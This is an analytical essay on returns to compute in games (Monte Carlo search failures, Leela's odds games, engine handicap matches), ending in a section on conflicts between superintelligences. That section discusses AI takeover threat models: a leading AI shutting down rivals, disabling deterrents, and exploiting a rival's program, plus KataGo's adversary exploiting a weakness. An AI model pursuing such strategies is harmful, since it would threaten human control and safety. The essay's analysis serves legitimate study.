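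Monte Carlo tree search is vulnerable because it averages the results of the positions it visits after each move. In a game with two moves per turn and a critical rate of 1, White is winning in 100% of positions right after its good move and 0% right after its bad one. Over the next three turns, the figures become 100% and 50%, then 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%, so the difference halves every turn. If the search spreads its visits evenly, most of them go to the deepest positions it reaches, where the percentages for the two moves are almost the same.

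Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this can mislead the search even when it evaluates every position perfectly. Their proof requires a very large value of c, the constant that controls how widely the search explores (about 330 for a search of only 100 positions). In their experiments, the problem appeared at much lower values of c.

They estimated critical rates for large samples of chess positions to see how closely chess resembles these games. Between 40% and 50% of positions had rates above 0.9. Later in the game, most positions had rates below 0.1 or above 0.9, so chess seems to contain both very forgiving and very unforgiving stretches.

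These estimates probably exaggerate the danger. Nguyen and Ramanujan ignored draws and counted a position as a win for whichever side Stockfish preferred, so many of the moves they counted as losing may only have turned a slight advantage into a slight disadvantage in a drawn game. They also found few signs of the problem when Monte Carlo tree search played Pearl's game, and they left open whether it occurs in real games. In matches, Braun's chess network and KataGo both did better with more search, up to the largest amounts tested.

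### Larger networks that play worse

Neumann and Gros found a similar problem in training. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, the ratings of AlphaZero players in Oware and checkers rose steadily with network size and then began to fall.

The Oware players had not simply reached perfect play, because a second set, trained with different settings, reached higher ratings.

Neumann and Gros think the cause is how often different positions occur. In Connect Four and Pentago, where strength rises regularly with size, the board fills up and late positions vary so much that each one is rare. In Oware and checkers, players remove pieces as the game goes on, so many different games end in the same few positions. For example, two opposing kings can stand on a checkers board in only 992 ways. Players can also move the last few kings around for a long time, and about half of the checkers games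 ended in a draw after 40 turns without a capture.

In Oware, the hundred most common positions were all openings, but slightly further down the frequency ranking, more than 80% were late positions. Smaller networks judged the openings well and the late positions badly. Larger networks judged the late positions better but the openings worse. This hurts play overall, because a short search can find good moves near the end of the game but not in the opening.

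The largest Oware network's error on openings fell early in training, levelled off and then rose, while its error on late positions kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest that this happens because the value of an opening depends on how well the players handle the rest of the game, so it changes as they improve. The value of a nearly finished game hardly changes. A large network may therefore learn to evaluate late positions accurately but fail to relearn the openings.

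The evidence supports this account but doesn't prove it. The decline appeared only in the two games where late positions are common, and the sample was only four games. In checkers, late positions become common more gradually, which makes the link harder to see. Removing all late positions from training also didn't fix the decline in Oware. Neumann and Gros think this may be because the training data that makes large networks play worse only partly overlaps with late positions.

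### Would a player notice?

A player with more compute doesn't have to use all of it. If a shallower search or a smaller network plays better, the player can switch to that, or retrain the larger network with different settings. These failures therefore put the player at a disadvantage only if it doesn't notice them.

Testing for an overall decline is fairly easy. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend measuring performance at several search budgets before relying on a program. If a deeper search scores 48% against a shallower one in a game without draws, the shortfall from 50% is twice the standard error after about 2,500 games. A network a tenth the size takes roughly a tenth of the compute to train on the same number of games, so training one for comparison adds little to the total compute.

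The largest Oware network became less accurate at evaluating openings even as its average error kept falling during training, so anyone tracking only that error could miss the problem. Matches against smaller networks would have revealed the decline.

Matches are less useful for finding weaknesses that affect only some positions. In the chess endgames, deeper search helped on average, so a program could pass every overall test and still choose worse moves in one position out of fifteen when it searched deeper. Searching less throughout the game would weaken its play in most of the others. An opponent who knew the weak positions could try to steer the game towards them, as KataGo's adversary did with looped groups.

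## Odds games: superior play from a worse starting position

In an odds game, the stronger player starts with a handicap, such as a missing piece. The contests discussed so far started from equal positions or had each player play both sides of an opening. Odds games show how far better play can make up for a worse starting position. Chess engines can now beat almost any grandmaster in fast games while starting without a knight, but they lose almost every game with the same handicap against an opponent of their own strength.

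### Komodo's matches against grandmasters

Between 2015 and 2020, the engine Komodo could beat strong players after giving them a pawn, and sometimes two, but not a knight. ChessBase's *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* describes a 2015 match against Neuman, who was rated 2468. At a handicap of more than one pawn, Neuman set up a solid pawn structure, exchanged pieces and won three games in a row from the resulting endgames. When Komodo then gave only one pawn, Neuman lost in 34 moves.

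In January 2016, Hikaru Nakamura, rated 2787, played four games against Komodo, each with a different handicap (Kaufman, *Nakamura vs. Komodo*). Each side had 45 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. Nakamura drew the two games in which Komodo started without a pawn, and a third in which Komodo started without a rook and Nakamura without a knight. He lost the last game, in which he began with three free moves.

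*Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* reports that in April 2020 the chess engine Komodo gave knight odds to the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, rated 2508, and lost 5–1. The games were played with 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. Smerdon won the final game in 85 moves, and in *Knight Slays Dragon* he describes blocking the position with pawns, which left Komodo no chance for tactics.

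### Leela's odds versions

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a free program modelled on AlphaZero. Its first knight-odds version lost to grandmaster David Navara in March 2024, winning two games, drawing two and losing six. That version used an ordinary Leela network with a setting called contempt, which makes the program play as if its opponent were weaker.

The developers then trained a network specially for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training it on knight-odds games between the first version and an engine that imitates strong human play. In December 2024 the new version played Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that in games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, Leela scored 8 out of 10 against Liang, up from 1½ out of 6 against Navara.

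The table shows results for the specially trained networks. In most of these games Leela took one or two seconds per move, so a slower game gave extra time only to the human.

| Leela's handicap | Human's time | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Fabiano Caruana, world number two | 8½ out of 9 |
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Awonder Liang | 8 out of 10 |
| Knight | Slower games | Awonder Liang | 1½ out of 4 |
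| Knight | 15 min + 10 s | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 out of 18 |
| Knight | 60 min + 30 s | Joel Benjamin, rated 2473 | 3½ out of 8 |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2714 | 44½ out of 59 |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | Club players and masters, average 2166 | 22 out of 31 |
| Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong | 14 out of 34 |

Benjamin, a former US champion, had a much lower rating than Caruana. He still won the match, with two wins, five draws and one loss, according to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

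The rook-odds games give a rough estimate of how much the extra time helped the human players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) converts each score into a performance rating, the rating at which that score would be expected. Leela performed at 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones, a difference of about 600 Elo. People are usually estimated to play about 500 Elo better in slow games than in fast ones. Many of the players in Jerusalem were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings, so the true difference may be smaller than 600.

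Even with an extra rook and 90 minutes, the humans had to play very accurately to win. Nobody in Jerusalem won with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 92%. The tournament report estimates that an evenly matched human in slow games would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds.

In March 2026, Kaufman, who runs Leela's odds versions at home, offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 games at a still larger handicap, with Leela playing without its queen and the opponent without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong masters, most of whom had three minutes for the whole game. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so this added over a minute to a three-minute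 game. Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, eventually won the prize by 20 points to 14.

### Why expecting perfect replies makes play worse

Benjamin had far more thinking time than Leela, but Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, says tests showed that more time would have made Leela play worse. With a deeper search, Leela finds the opponent's best replies, evaluates every move as losing, and picks the one that would hold out longest against a top engine, which is often not the move a human would find hardest to answer.

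Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, discusses a position in which Black can either give up a rook or allow a checkmate that begins with a sacrifice. Both lose against perfect play, but giving up the rook is much like resigning, whereas even a grandmaster might miss the mate.

Here deeper search makes a program's evaluations more accurate, unlike in the games where it made them less accurate. But the accurate evaluation of every move is "lost", so the program can't use the evaluations to choose between moves.

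Ameya Joshi developed a search method that avoids the problem. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) compares it with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search in games where Leela starts without its queen against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Both methods begin by giving more visits to replies that look good for the opponent. After N visits to a position where the opponent is to move, with N set in advance, Joshi's method freezes each reply's share of the visits. If a reply received n of those N visits, the search keeps choosing it with probability n/N, even if it turns out to be a mistake. The search on Leela's own turns continues as usual.

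Suppose Leela considers setting a trap. In the first ten visits, the search gives eight to a natural reply that falls into the trap and two to the reply that refutes it. The natural reply gives Leela a 60% chance of winning, and the refutation gives it none. An ordinary search would keep shifting visits to the refutation until the trap looked worthless. Joshi's method freezes the shares at 80% and 20%, so it values the trap at 0.8 × 60%, or 48%, and uses extra compute to work out how to exploit the likely mistake.

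The program must still rely on an estimate of its opponent's strength. Before Leela used Joshi's method, its developers limited it to about 20,000 positions per move at knight odds and 800 at queen odds. Against engines that imitate grandmasters playing fast games, about 15,000 had worked best at knight odds. But Leela lost two of its first three games against Benjamin, who had an hour per game. Kaufman raised the limit to 30,000, and Leela won one of the remaining five games and drew the other four. The improvement could be luck, but in nearly 1,700 games after the change, Leela lost only two, apart from technical failures.

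Leela also loses points when it overestimates its opponent. In Jerusalem, it often accepted an early draw by repetition against weaker players it might have beaten, because it was set to treat every opponent as strong enough to score 50%. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that Leela could improve by studying a particular player's past games to predict their mistakes.

Leela also avoids exchanging pieces. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, argues that this helps against any opponent, because trailing by eight units of material to nine is better than trailing by four to five. More pieces also give the opponent more ways to go wrong. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played about fifteen ordinary games of chess describes beating Leela, after several attempts, when it started without its bishops and knights. Once most of the remaining pieces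 were gone, Leela had so few possible moves that the player could check each one for danger.

### Handicap stones in Go

In Go, the weaker player traditionally receives a head start of two or more stones. Moving first is worth about seven points, roughly the usual komi. An extra stone is worth about 14 points because it effectively transfers the first move from White to Black. With two stones on the board, White to move and no komi, Black is therefore about 21 points ahead.

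Go professionals used to guess that the best of them would need two to four stones against a perfect player. In 2018 the program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won. In 2019 Lee Sedol took two stones in two games against the Korean program HanDol and won one. HanDol received 7.5 points of komi in those games, which reduced Lee's head start to about 14 points. Since these programs were not perfect, the gap between professional and perfect play is probably at least two stones, but there are too few games to tell how much larger it is.

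Handicaps between related programs can be misleading. DeepMind reported in 2017 that a new version of AlphaGo was three stones stronger than the one that had beaten Lee, but cautioned that this came from games between the two versions and might not hold against humans. Pelrine's win after giving KataGo nine stones, a head start of well over 100 points, also depended on the particular opponent, because he exploited a single weakness in KataGo's play.

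### Engines giving odds to engines

Matches between engines test more directly whether skill can overcome a handicap, because engines, unlike people, don't tire or run short of time. In *Stockfish Handicap Matches*, Kaufman (2020) reports having Komodo 14 play 1,000 very fast games against itself, with White missing a knight. White won one, drew one and lost 998.

In the same forum thread, the chess programmer Ed Schröder matched Stockfish 11 without a knight against engines with all their pieces. Both sides had the same time, which Schröder doubled for each new test. The table shows how many points Stockfish scored in each set of 100 games.

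| Opponent | 10 s per 40 moves | 20 s | 40 s | 80 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo 14 | 5½ | 3½ | 2½ | 0 |
| Houdini 6 | 15 | 9 | 6½ | 4 |
| Laser 1.7 | 17½ | 18½ | 25 | 17½ |
| rofChade 2.3 | 19½ | 14 | 15½ | 12½ |
| Arasan 22 | 50 | 46 | 43½ | 37½ |

Stockfish's average score across the five opponents fell from 21.5% to 14.3% as the time increased eightfold. Individual results vary by several points through luck, and Laser's show no clear trend. But at the slowest setting, Komodo made so few serious mistakes that Stockfish didn't get a single draw.

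The table exaggerates how well Stockfish can do without a knight. Many of the games began from randomly generated openings, which Kaufman estimates made White's task about a pawn easier. With more realistic openings, Stockfish's score against Arasan at 40 seconds fell from 43½% to 13½%. With these openings at the same speed, Kaufman estimated that Stockfish would break even against an opponent rated about 2750 on an engine rating list where Stockfish had 3537, so an advantage of almost 800 Elo made up for the knight.

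In Komodo's games against itself, starting without the knight lowered its performance by the equivalent of more than 1,100 Elo, although scores so close to zero don't give a precise rating. Kaufman suggests that giving odds is harder against an opponent with the same knowledge than against one with different skills.

These matches gave both sides more time, so they don't isolate the value of extra compute for the side with the handicap. Joshi's queen-odds test does isolate it, but only against one fallible opponent. Nobody seems to have repeated the test against increasingly strong opponents while giving extra time only to the side missing a piece.

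### Waiting for a mistake

Komodo's 998 losses leave little doubt that a player who starts without a knight will lose to perfect play, however much compute that player has, although nobody has proved it. Starting without a pawn may still be a draw, in which case a perfect player could give a pawn to anyone without losing.

Against an imperfect opponent, a simple calculation shows how the value of extra compute depends on the opponent's skill. Suppose the opponent has a probability p of throwing away the win on each move, and the game lasts 70 moves. The chance of at least one such mistake is

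1 − (1 − p)^70

If p is 1%, the chance is 51%. If extra compute lets the stronger player set problems twice as hard, so that p doubles to 2%, the chance rises to 76%. Against a much better opponent, whose p is 0.01%, the same doubling raises the chance from 0.7% to 1.4%.

Real mistakes are not independent, and one is often not enough to lose the game. In Jerusalem, Leela usually needed a serious error from its opponent to get close to equality and then several smaller ones to win. A stronger opponent makes fewer serious and small errors, and is also more likely to exchange pieces and end the game before making any.

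## Contests between superintelligences with unequal resources

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. Games give mixed evidence on whether one with ten times its rival's compute would win a conflict between them. A Hex player with ten times its opponent's training compute wins about 95% of games until one of them nears perfect play, but in top-level correspondence chess, extra compute wins almost no additional games. Researchers draw opposite conclusions from chess about what superior intelligence can achieve outside games, largely because they disagree about how much room real conflicts leave for better play.

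### The case that more intelligence keeps winning

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks how much an AI could gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. Chess seems to suggest that the gain would be small, because exponentially more compute produces only a linear gain in Elo. If all thinking works this way, self-improvement soon becomes very slow, an outcome Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle". Princeton University's technology policy centre, CITP, makes this argument in a blog post. It calculates that if an AI's rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly.

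The side with more compute still has an advantage despite diminishing returns of this kind, since both sides need more compute for each further gain. As Yudkowsky notes, a fixed Elo gap should give the same winning chances at any level, so a tenfold advantage in compute helps as much between two superintelligences as between two beginners, as long as neither is close to perfect play.

The result therefore depends on how high the ceiling is. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to think it is far above human ability. Brains that evolved for life on the savanna can play chess and write software, but they do both inefficiently. Their neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so large gains in ability have not always required exponentially more hardware.

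Yudkowsky also considers an "end of science", in which minds above a certain level can understand nearly every useful possibility that physics allows. More intelligence would then add little, much as more compute adds little to a perfect checkers player. He admits that every future technology people can imagine seems within human understanding, but he considers this weak evidence because people can't list the technologies they have failed to imagine.

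Most of this evidence concerns the room for improvement above humans, but two superintelligences could both be far above us and still be close to the ceiling. Yudkowsky would probably reply that nobody can reliably put limits on what a smarter agent might do, just as nobody in the eleventh century could have predicted what people can do today. But he concedes that an argument from unknown possibilities seems impossible to defeat, which makes it insensitive to the facts. It is a good reason to be unsure where the ceiling is, but it can't show that the ceiling is high.

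Yudkowsky also thinks the side with less hardware can win. He compares Deep Blue, rated about 2700 and running at 11.8 billion operations per second, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, rated 3202 at 2.4 billion. Taken literally, those ratings mean Deep Rybka would score 95% against Deep Blue with a fifth of the compute. He expects better algorithms to matter more than hardware in AI too. If so, a superintelligence with a tenth of its rival's compute could win with a better design, unless the rival used its extra compute to find better designs.

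Yudkowsky also describes a 1999 game in which Garry Kasparov played a team of internet users, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Kasparov won in 62 moves, although by Yudkowsky's rough count the team had ten thousand times as many synapses, the connections between brain cells. Team members could share ideas only by talking, and a strong player couldn't copy skills into a weaker one. Kasparov was also reading the team's discussions during the game, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in a note, which makes the example less impressive. AIs could copy skills directly, but they would still lose some compute to coordination, as Stockfish does when it runs on many processor threads.

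### Whether a small lead grows

A lead in time can become a lead in resources. If two AIs improve along the same path, seven days apart, and their capability grows linearly, the leader is less than 1% ahead after a thousand days. If their capability doubles every thirty days, the leader is always 18% ahead. In a simple model of explosive growth, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before some final limit, so the leader is 23% ahead when it has thirty days left and eight times as capable as the other AI when it has one day left.

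Yudkowsky thinks something like the explosive case is likely, and that a project seven days ahead might be able to shut down or restrict its competitors. He contrasts this with a view he roughly attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, in which AIs trade improvements and none gets far ahead. Countries often catch up this way. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year when Australia's was growing at 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge others had already produced.

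Enemies have less reason to trade, but knowledge can still spread through publication or theft. Yudkowsky says the rapid progress of open-source chess programs helped persuade him that Hanson's scenario is not completely unthinkable.

### The case that foresight runs out

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that superior intelligence is much less useful for long-term strategy than for chess. More compute can make a weather model far more accurate a few days ahead, but beyond some horizon even the best model does no better than a simple average. Business and politics involve many people who are hard to predict, so an elaborate ten-year plan may do no better than a rule of thumb.

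Barak and Edelman discuss AIs with long-term goals that compete against humans who have AI assistants. Their argument also suggests that a superintelligence could survive against a modestly stronger one, because the stronger one couldn't see far enough ahead to carry out a plan that the weaker one couldn't disrupt.

Barak and Edelman support the argument with cognitive test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. But heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 above average in the same data, so ability may still matter at the top. Human scores are also weak evidence about minds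 far outside the human range.

Unpredictability doesn't eliminate the advantage of extra resources. Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days. A side that starts with a tenth of the error can forecast about 6.6 days further ahead with the same accuracy, because an error takes 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold. Another tenfold reduction in the starting error adds another 6.6 days. Similarly, each doubling of compute adds a roughly equal amount to a chess program's search depth. Whether an extra week of foresight decides a conflict depends on what a side can do in that week.

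Barak and Edelman also argue that long plans are hard to learn. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a plan of 500 steps succeeds less than 1% of the time, so training produces few successes to learn from. Programs such as AlphaZero could play millions of practice games and return to any position. A superintelligence couldn't replay a real war, though it could practise in an accurate simulation if it had one. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding success, had achieved little outside games when Barak and Edelman wrote, but it has since become a standard way to train AI agents.

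Two readers objected in the comments on the essay. One wrote that an AI needs to find only one long-term plan with a large advantage, so it isn't enough to show that such plans usually fail. The other pointed out that scientists also pursue long-term programmes, although Barak and Edelman class science as short-term work. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

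The biggest difficulty in applying their argument to two superintelligences is that they expect AI to be extremely useful for short-term work such as engineering and hacking. In their scenario, the humans have plenty of AI engineers too, but a superintelligence with a tenth of its rival's compute might have only a tenth as many as its rival. If better weapons, software or factories decide the conflict, limits on foresight will not protect the weaker one.

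### What economists' formulas predict

Economists use formulas called contest success functions to model how resources affect the chance of winning in lobbying, lawsuits and wars. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares two forms. One is the ratio form, which Gordon Tullock introduced to study competition for government favours. It is the same as the expected-score formula from games, with resources in place of compute and an exponent m in place of k. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests "rich-rewarding" if the exponent is above 1 and "poor-rewarding" if it is below 1. Hex would be rich-rewarding and Connect Four poor-rewarding.

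The difference form depends on how many more units one side has:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(s(C2 − C1)))

Here p is the first side's chance of winning, C1 and C2 are the two sides' resources, and s sets how much each extra unit matters. Elo's formula has this form when C1 and C2 are ratings. Jia and Skaperdas (2011) point out in *Technologies of Conflict* that the two forms differ only by a logarithm. If ratings rise with the logarithm of compute, as they do over much of the range in many games, the difference in ratings in Elo's formula becomes a ratio of compute.

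Luck also works differently in the two forms. Jia and Skaperdas explain that each side's performance can be modeled as its resources multiplied by luck, which gives the ratio form, or as its resources plus luck, which gives the difference form. Added luck matters less as both sides' resources grow.

The table shows how likely a side is to win with a tenth of its opponent's resources. It uses 0.04 for s, a value from Hirshleifer's examples.

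| Resources of the two sides | Ratio form, m = 1 | Ratio form, m = 0.605 | Difference form, s = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 10 | 9% | 20% | 41% |
| 10 against 100 | 9% | 20% | 3% |
| 100 against 1,000 | 9% | 20% | About 1 in 4 × 10^15 |

A side with a tenth of the resources has the same chance of winning at any scale in the ratio form, but almost no chance in the difference form once both sides are large. The two forms also give different results for close contests. If one side has 100,000 units and the other 99,000, the larger side is almost certain to win in the difference form but has barely more than a 50% chance in the ratio form. Choosing the wrong form could therefore cause a much larger error than misjudging how much compute each side has.

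Hirshleifer suggests using the ratio form for battles in the open, where both sides have full information and their weapons stay effective. He thinks the difference form suits conflicts where there are places to hide, information is poor, and the victor tires or gets distracted. In such conflicts, even a side that doesn't fight may keep something. If s is 0.04, a side that commits nothing against an opponent's 100 units still has a 1.8% chance of winning, or keeps 1.8% of the prize if the sides can divide it.

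Battle records provide some evidence, but Jia and Skaperdas describe the research as sparse. They report that Hwang (2009) found the ratio form a good fit for seventeenth-century European wars. Much of the data on the Second World War can't be used to test the difference form, because it gives only the ratio of the two sides' combat power.

In a 2002 study of battles since 1600, Rotte and Schmidt found that larger forces won more often. Raising the ratio of attackers to defenders by one increased the attacker's chance of success by about 5 percentage points, while better leadership added 45 and better intelligence added 26. Historians rated leadership after they knew who had won, so the ratings may exaggerate its importance. The records leave out conflicts in which the weaker side gave up without a fight, and none of the battles involved a compute advantage.

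Wars can also end in stalemate. Jia and Skaperdas describe a version of the ratio form that allows for this, in which the first side wins with probability C1 / (C1 + cC2) when m is 1. If c is 3, equal sides draw half their contests. Compared with a contest without stalemates, a side with a tenth of its opponent's resources sees its chance of winning fall from 9% to 3%, but its chance of avoiding defeat rises from 9% to 23%. The possibility of a draw therefore helps a side that only needs to survive.

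### An opponent with unlimited computation

In a finite game with no hidden information or chance, a side with unlimited compute can label every position as a win, a loss or a draw. A hypercomputer, a hypothetical machine that can solve problems no ordinary computer could ever solve, would reveal nothing more about the game, because an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could also label every position.

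If the game is a draw, even a hypercomputer therefore gains nothing against a perfect player, such as someone following the checkers proof.

A player with unlimited compute can still beat a strong but imperfect opponent, because it exploits every losing mistake and never throws away a winning position. How often it wins depends on how often the opponent makes such mistakes. If the opponent turns a draw into a loss in one game out of twenty, the unlimited player wins 5% of games and draws the rest. Its expected score is 52.5%, a lead of only 17 Elo. It has a 99.4% chance of winning at least one game out of a hundred, but only a 5% chance of winning any particular game.

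To win more often, the unlimited player has to steer the game towards positions where its opponent will make mistakes. Labels for perfect play don't identify those positions, but a copy of the opponent's program would. If the program always chooses the same move in the same situation, the unlimited player can simulate every possible game against it in advance and pick a winning one, if any exists. KataGo's adversary used its access to KataGo's network in a similar way.

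The weaker side can defend itself by keeping its program secret and choosing some of its moves at random. The randomness must come from a physical source, because an ordinary random-number program calculates its output from a starting number, and an opponent with unlimited compute could try every starting number until one reproduced the moves it had seen.

Unlimited compute could also break most everyday encryption by trying every key, but not a one-time pad, whose key is secret, truly random, as long as the message and used only once. Every possible message of that length matches some key, so trying every key doesn't reveal which message is real.

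### Conflicts without fixed rules

A perfect chess player knows every legal move, but in a real conflict the stronger side may discover moves that the weaker side doesn't know exist. This possibility favours the side with more compute, and is the main reason Yudkowsky distrusts attempts to limit what a smarter agent could do. History provides some support, since societies have often lost to weapons they had never seen. But the winners usually had other advantages too, so history doesn't show how much of their success came from thinking better.

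The weaker side can sometimes set the rules in one part of a conflict. Barak and Edelman suggest that AI could help people produce much more software that is mathematically proven secure. Such a proof is the closest thing to a drawing strategy in chess or checkers, because no amount of compute can find an attack that the proof rules out. But the proof covers only the system as described, so an attacker could still bribe an operator or tamper with the hardware.

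Chess players start with equal armies, but a superintelligence with a tenth of its rival's resources may start in a lost position rather than a drawn one, like a chess player without a knight. If the conflict has no guaranteed end, Zermelo's theorem no longer applies, because there may be no final result to work back from.

The stronger side may also be able to choose the contest. Ten times the compute gives a score of 95% in Hex, but about 57% in Fog of War chess at long time settings, if the gains measured there continue. The stronger side would therefore prefer contests like Hex. This choice could matter more than another tenfold increase in compute, which would raise its score in Fog of War chess only to about 65%.

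But the weaker side can choose its targets too. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) discusses Colonel Blotto games, in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields. In the classic version, whichever side sends more units to a battlefield wins it. Suppose the stronger side averages 10 units per battlefield and the weaker side averages 1. If the stronger side puts exactly 10 units on every battlefield, the weaker side can send slightly more than 10 to almost a tenth of them and win those.

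The stronger side does better by being unpredictable. Suppose it sends a random number of units to each battlefield, with every amount from 0 to 20 equally likely. Each unit the weaker side sends to a battlefield, up to 20, then adds 5 percentage points to its chance of winning there. With an average of 1 unit, it wins 5% of battlefields however it divides its forces. (This assumes that the sides have to keep to their budgets only on average.)

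The value of a 5% chance of winning each battlefield depends on how many each side needs to win. With 100 battlefields and independent results, the weaker side has a 99.4% chance of winning at least one, but almost no chance of winning a majority. A weaker superintelligence could therefore be dangerous if a single successful attack would be catastrophic, even if it had no realistic chance of gaining control. The same calculation favours the stronger side if it needs only a single breakthrough.

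### Speed, materials and bargaining

In chess, a player who thinks faster still has to wait for the opponent to move. In a real conflict, a faster side may be able to act several times before the other responds, and even one extra move can defeat perfect play. For example, suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player facing six stones loses if the opponent plays perfectly. With one extra move, that player can take one stone and then two, leaving the opponent to move with three stones, which is a losing position.

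Speed should therefore favour the side with more compute, but only if that side can turn compute into speed. Using ten times as many processors doesn't necessarily make a system ten times as fast, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Physical work can also cause delays. Yudkowsky calculates that a mind running a million times faster than a human could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He notes that astronomers who thought faster would still have to wait for telescopes, whereas mathematicians would not. Most laboratories close at night, which suggests to him that researchers' thinking time limits them more than their equipment does.

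*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, bringing new weapons and races to claim resources in space. If that century took four years, a side three months ahead would lead by about six years of progress at today's pace. This is a forecast, not evidence, but if it is right, a small head start could matter much more than it would in a game.

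Compute is also only one of the resources a side needs. Jia and Skaperdas treat military strength as something each side produces from inputs such as soldiers, equipment and logistics. Suppose strength equals C^a × R^(1−a), where C is compute, R is everything else and a is compute's share. If both sides have the same R, the effective exponent on compute is m × a instead of m. With m at 1 and a at 0.3, a side with ten times the compute has about twice the strength and a 67% chance of winning. The need for other resources therefore helps the side with less compute if both sides have similar amounts of them. It doesn't help a side that has a tenth of everything, and a stronger side could use its compute to acquire more of the other resources.

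The two sides might also avoid fighting. Suppose a prize is worth 100 to each side, and the stronger side has a 95% chance of winning it in a war but would suffer damage worth 10. Fighting is then worth 85 to the stronger side and at most 5 to the weaker side, so both would gain from an agreement that gave the weaker side between 5 and 15. If the weaker side could inflict damage worth 30 while losing, it could demand up to 35, even without the resources to match its rival.

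Barak and Edelman list deterrence and prevention, along with teaching AIs good values, as ways to make AI safe. They cite mutually assured destruction as evidence for deterrence, crediting it with keeping Russia and the United States out of a nuclear war. But a superintelligence could find a way to disable such a deterrent, and its rival might not know until it was too late.

Whether peace can last also depends on how resources affect the chance of winning. Hirshleifer shows that in the ratio form, two unarmed sides each have a reason to arm, because either could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 100% by spending any amount. In the difference form, a small amount adds only a little, so both may do best by spending nothing. *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* also studies how the type of contest affects whether countries settle or fight.

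Hirshleifer also gives an example of surrender, in which one side values the prize at 400, the other values it at 100, and s is again 0.04. The first side spends about 66 units. The other does best by spending nothing and keeps 6.7% of the prize, because each unit it spent would gain it less than one unit. In the ratio form, neither side surrenders completely, since a side that spends nothing gets nothing.

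Yudkowsky suggests that AIs might cooperate by inspecting each other's source code, which people can't do with each other's minds. But inspection would also give the stronger side the copy of its rival's program that it needs to search for weaknesses. An agreement also has to survive changes in the balance of power, and if the stronger side expects its lead to keep growing, it has less reason to accept a lasting agreement now.
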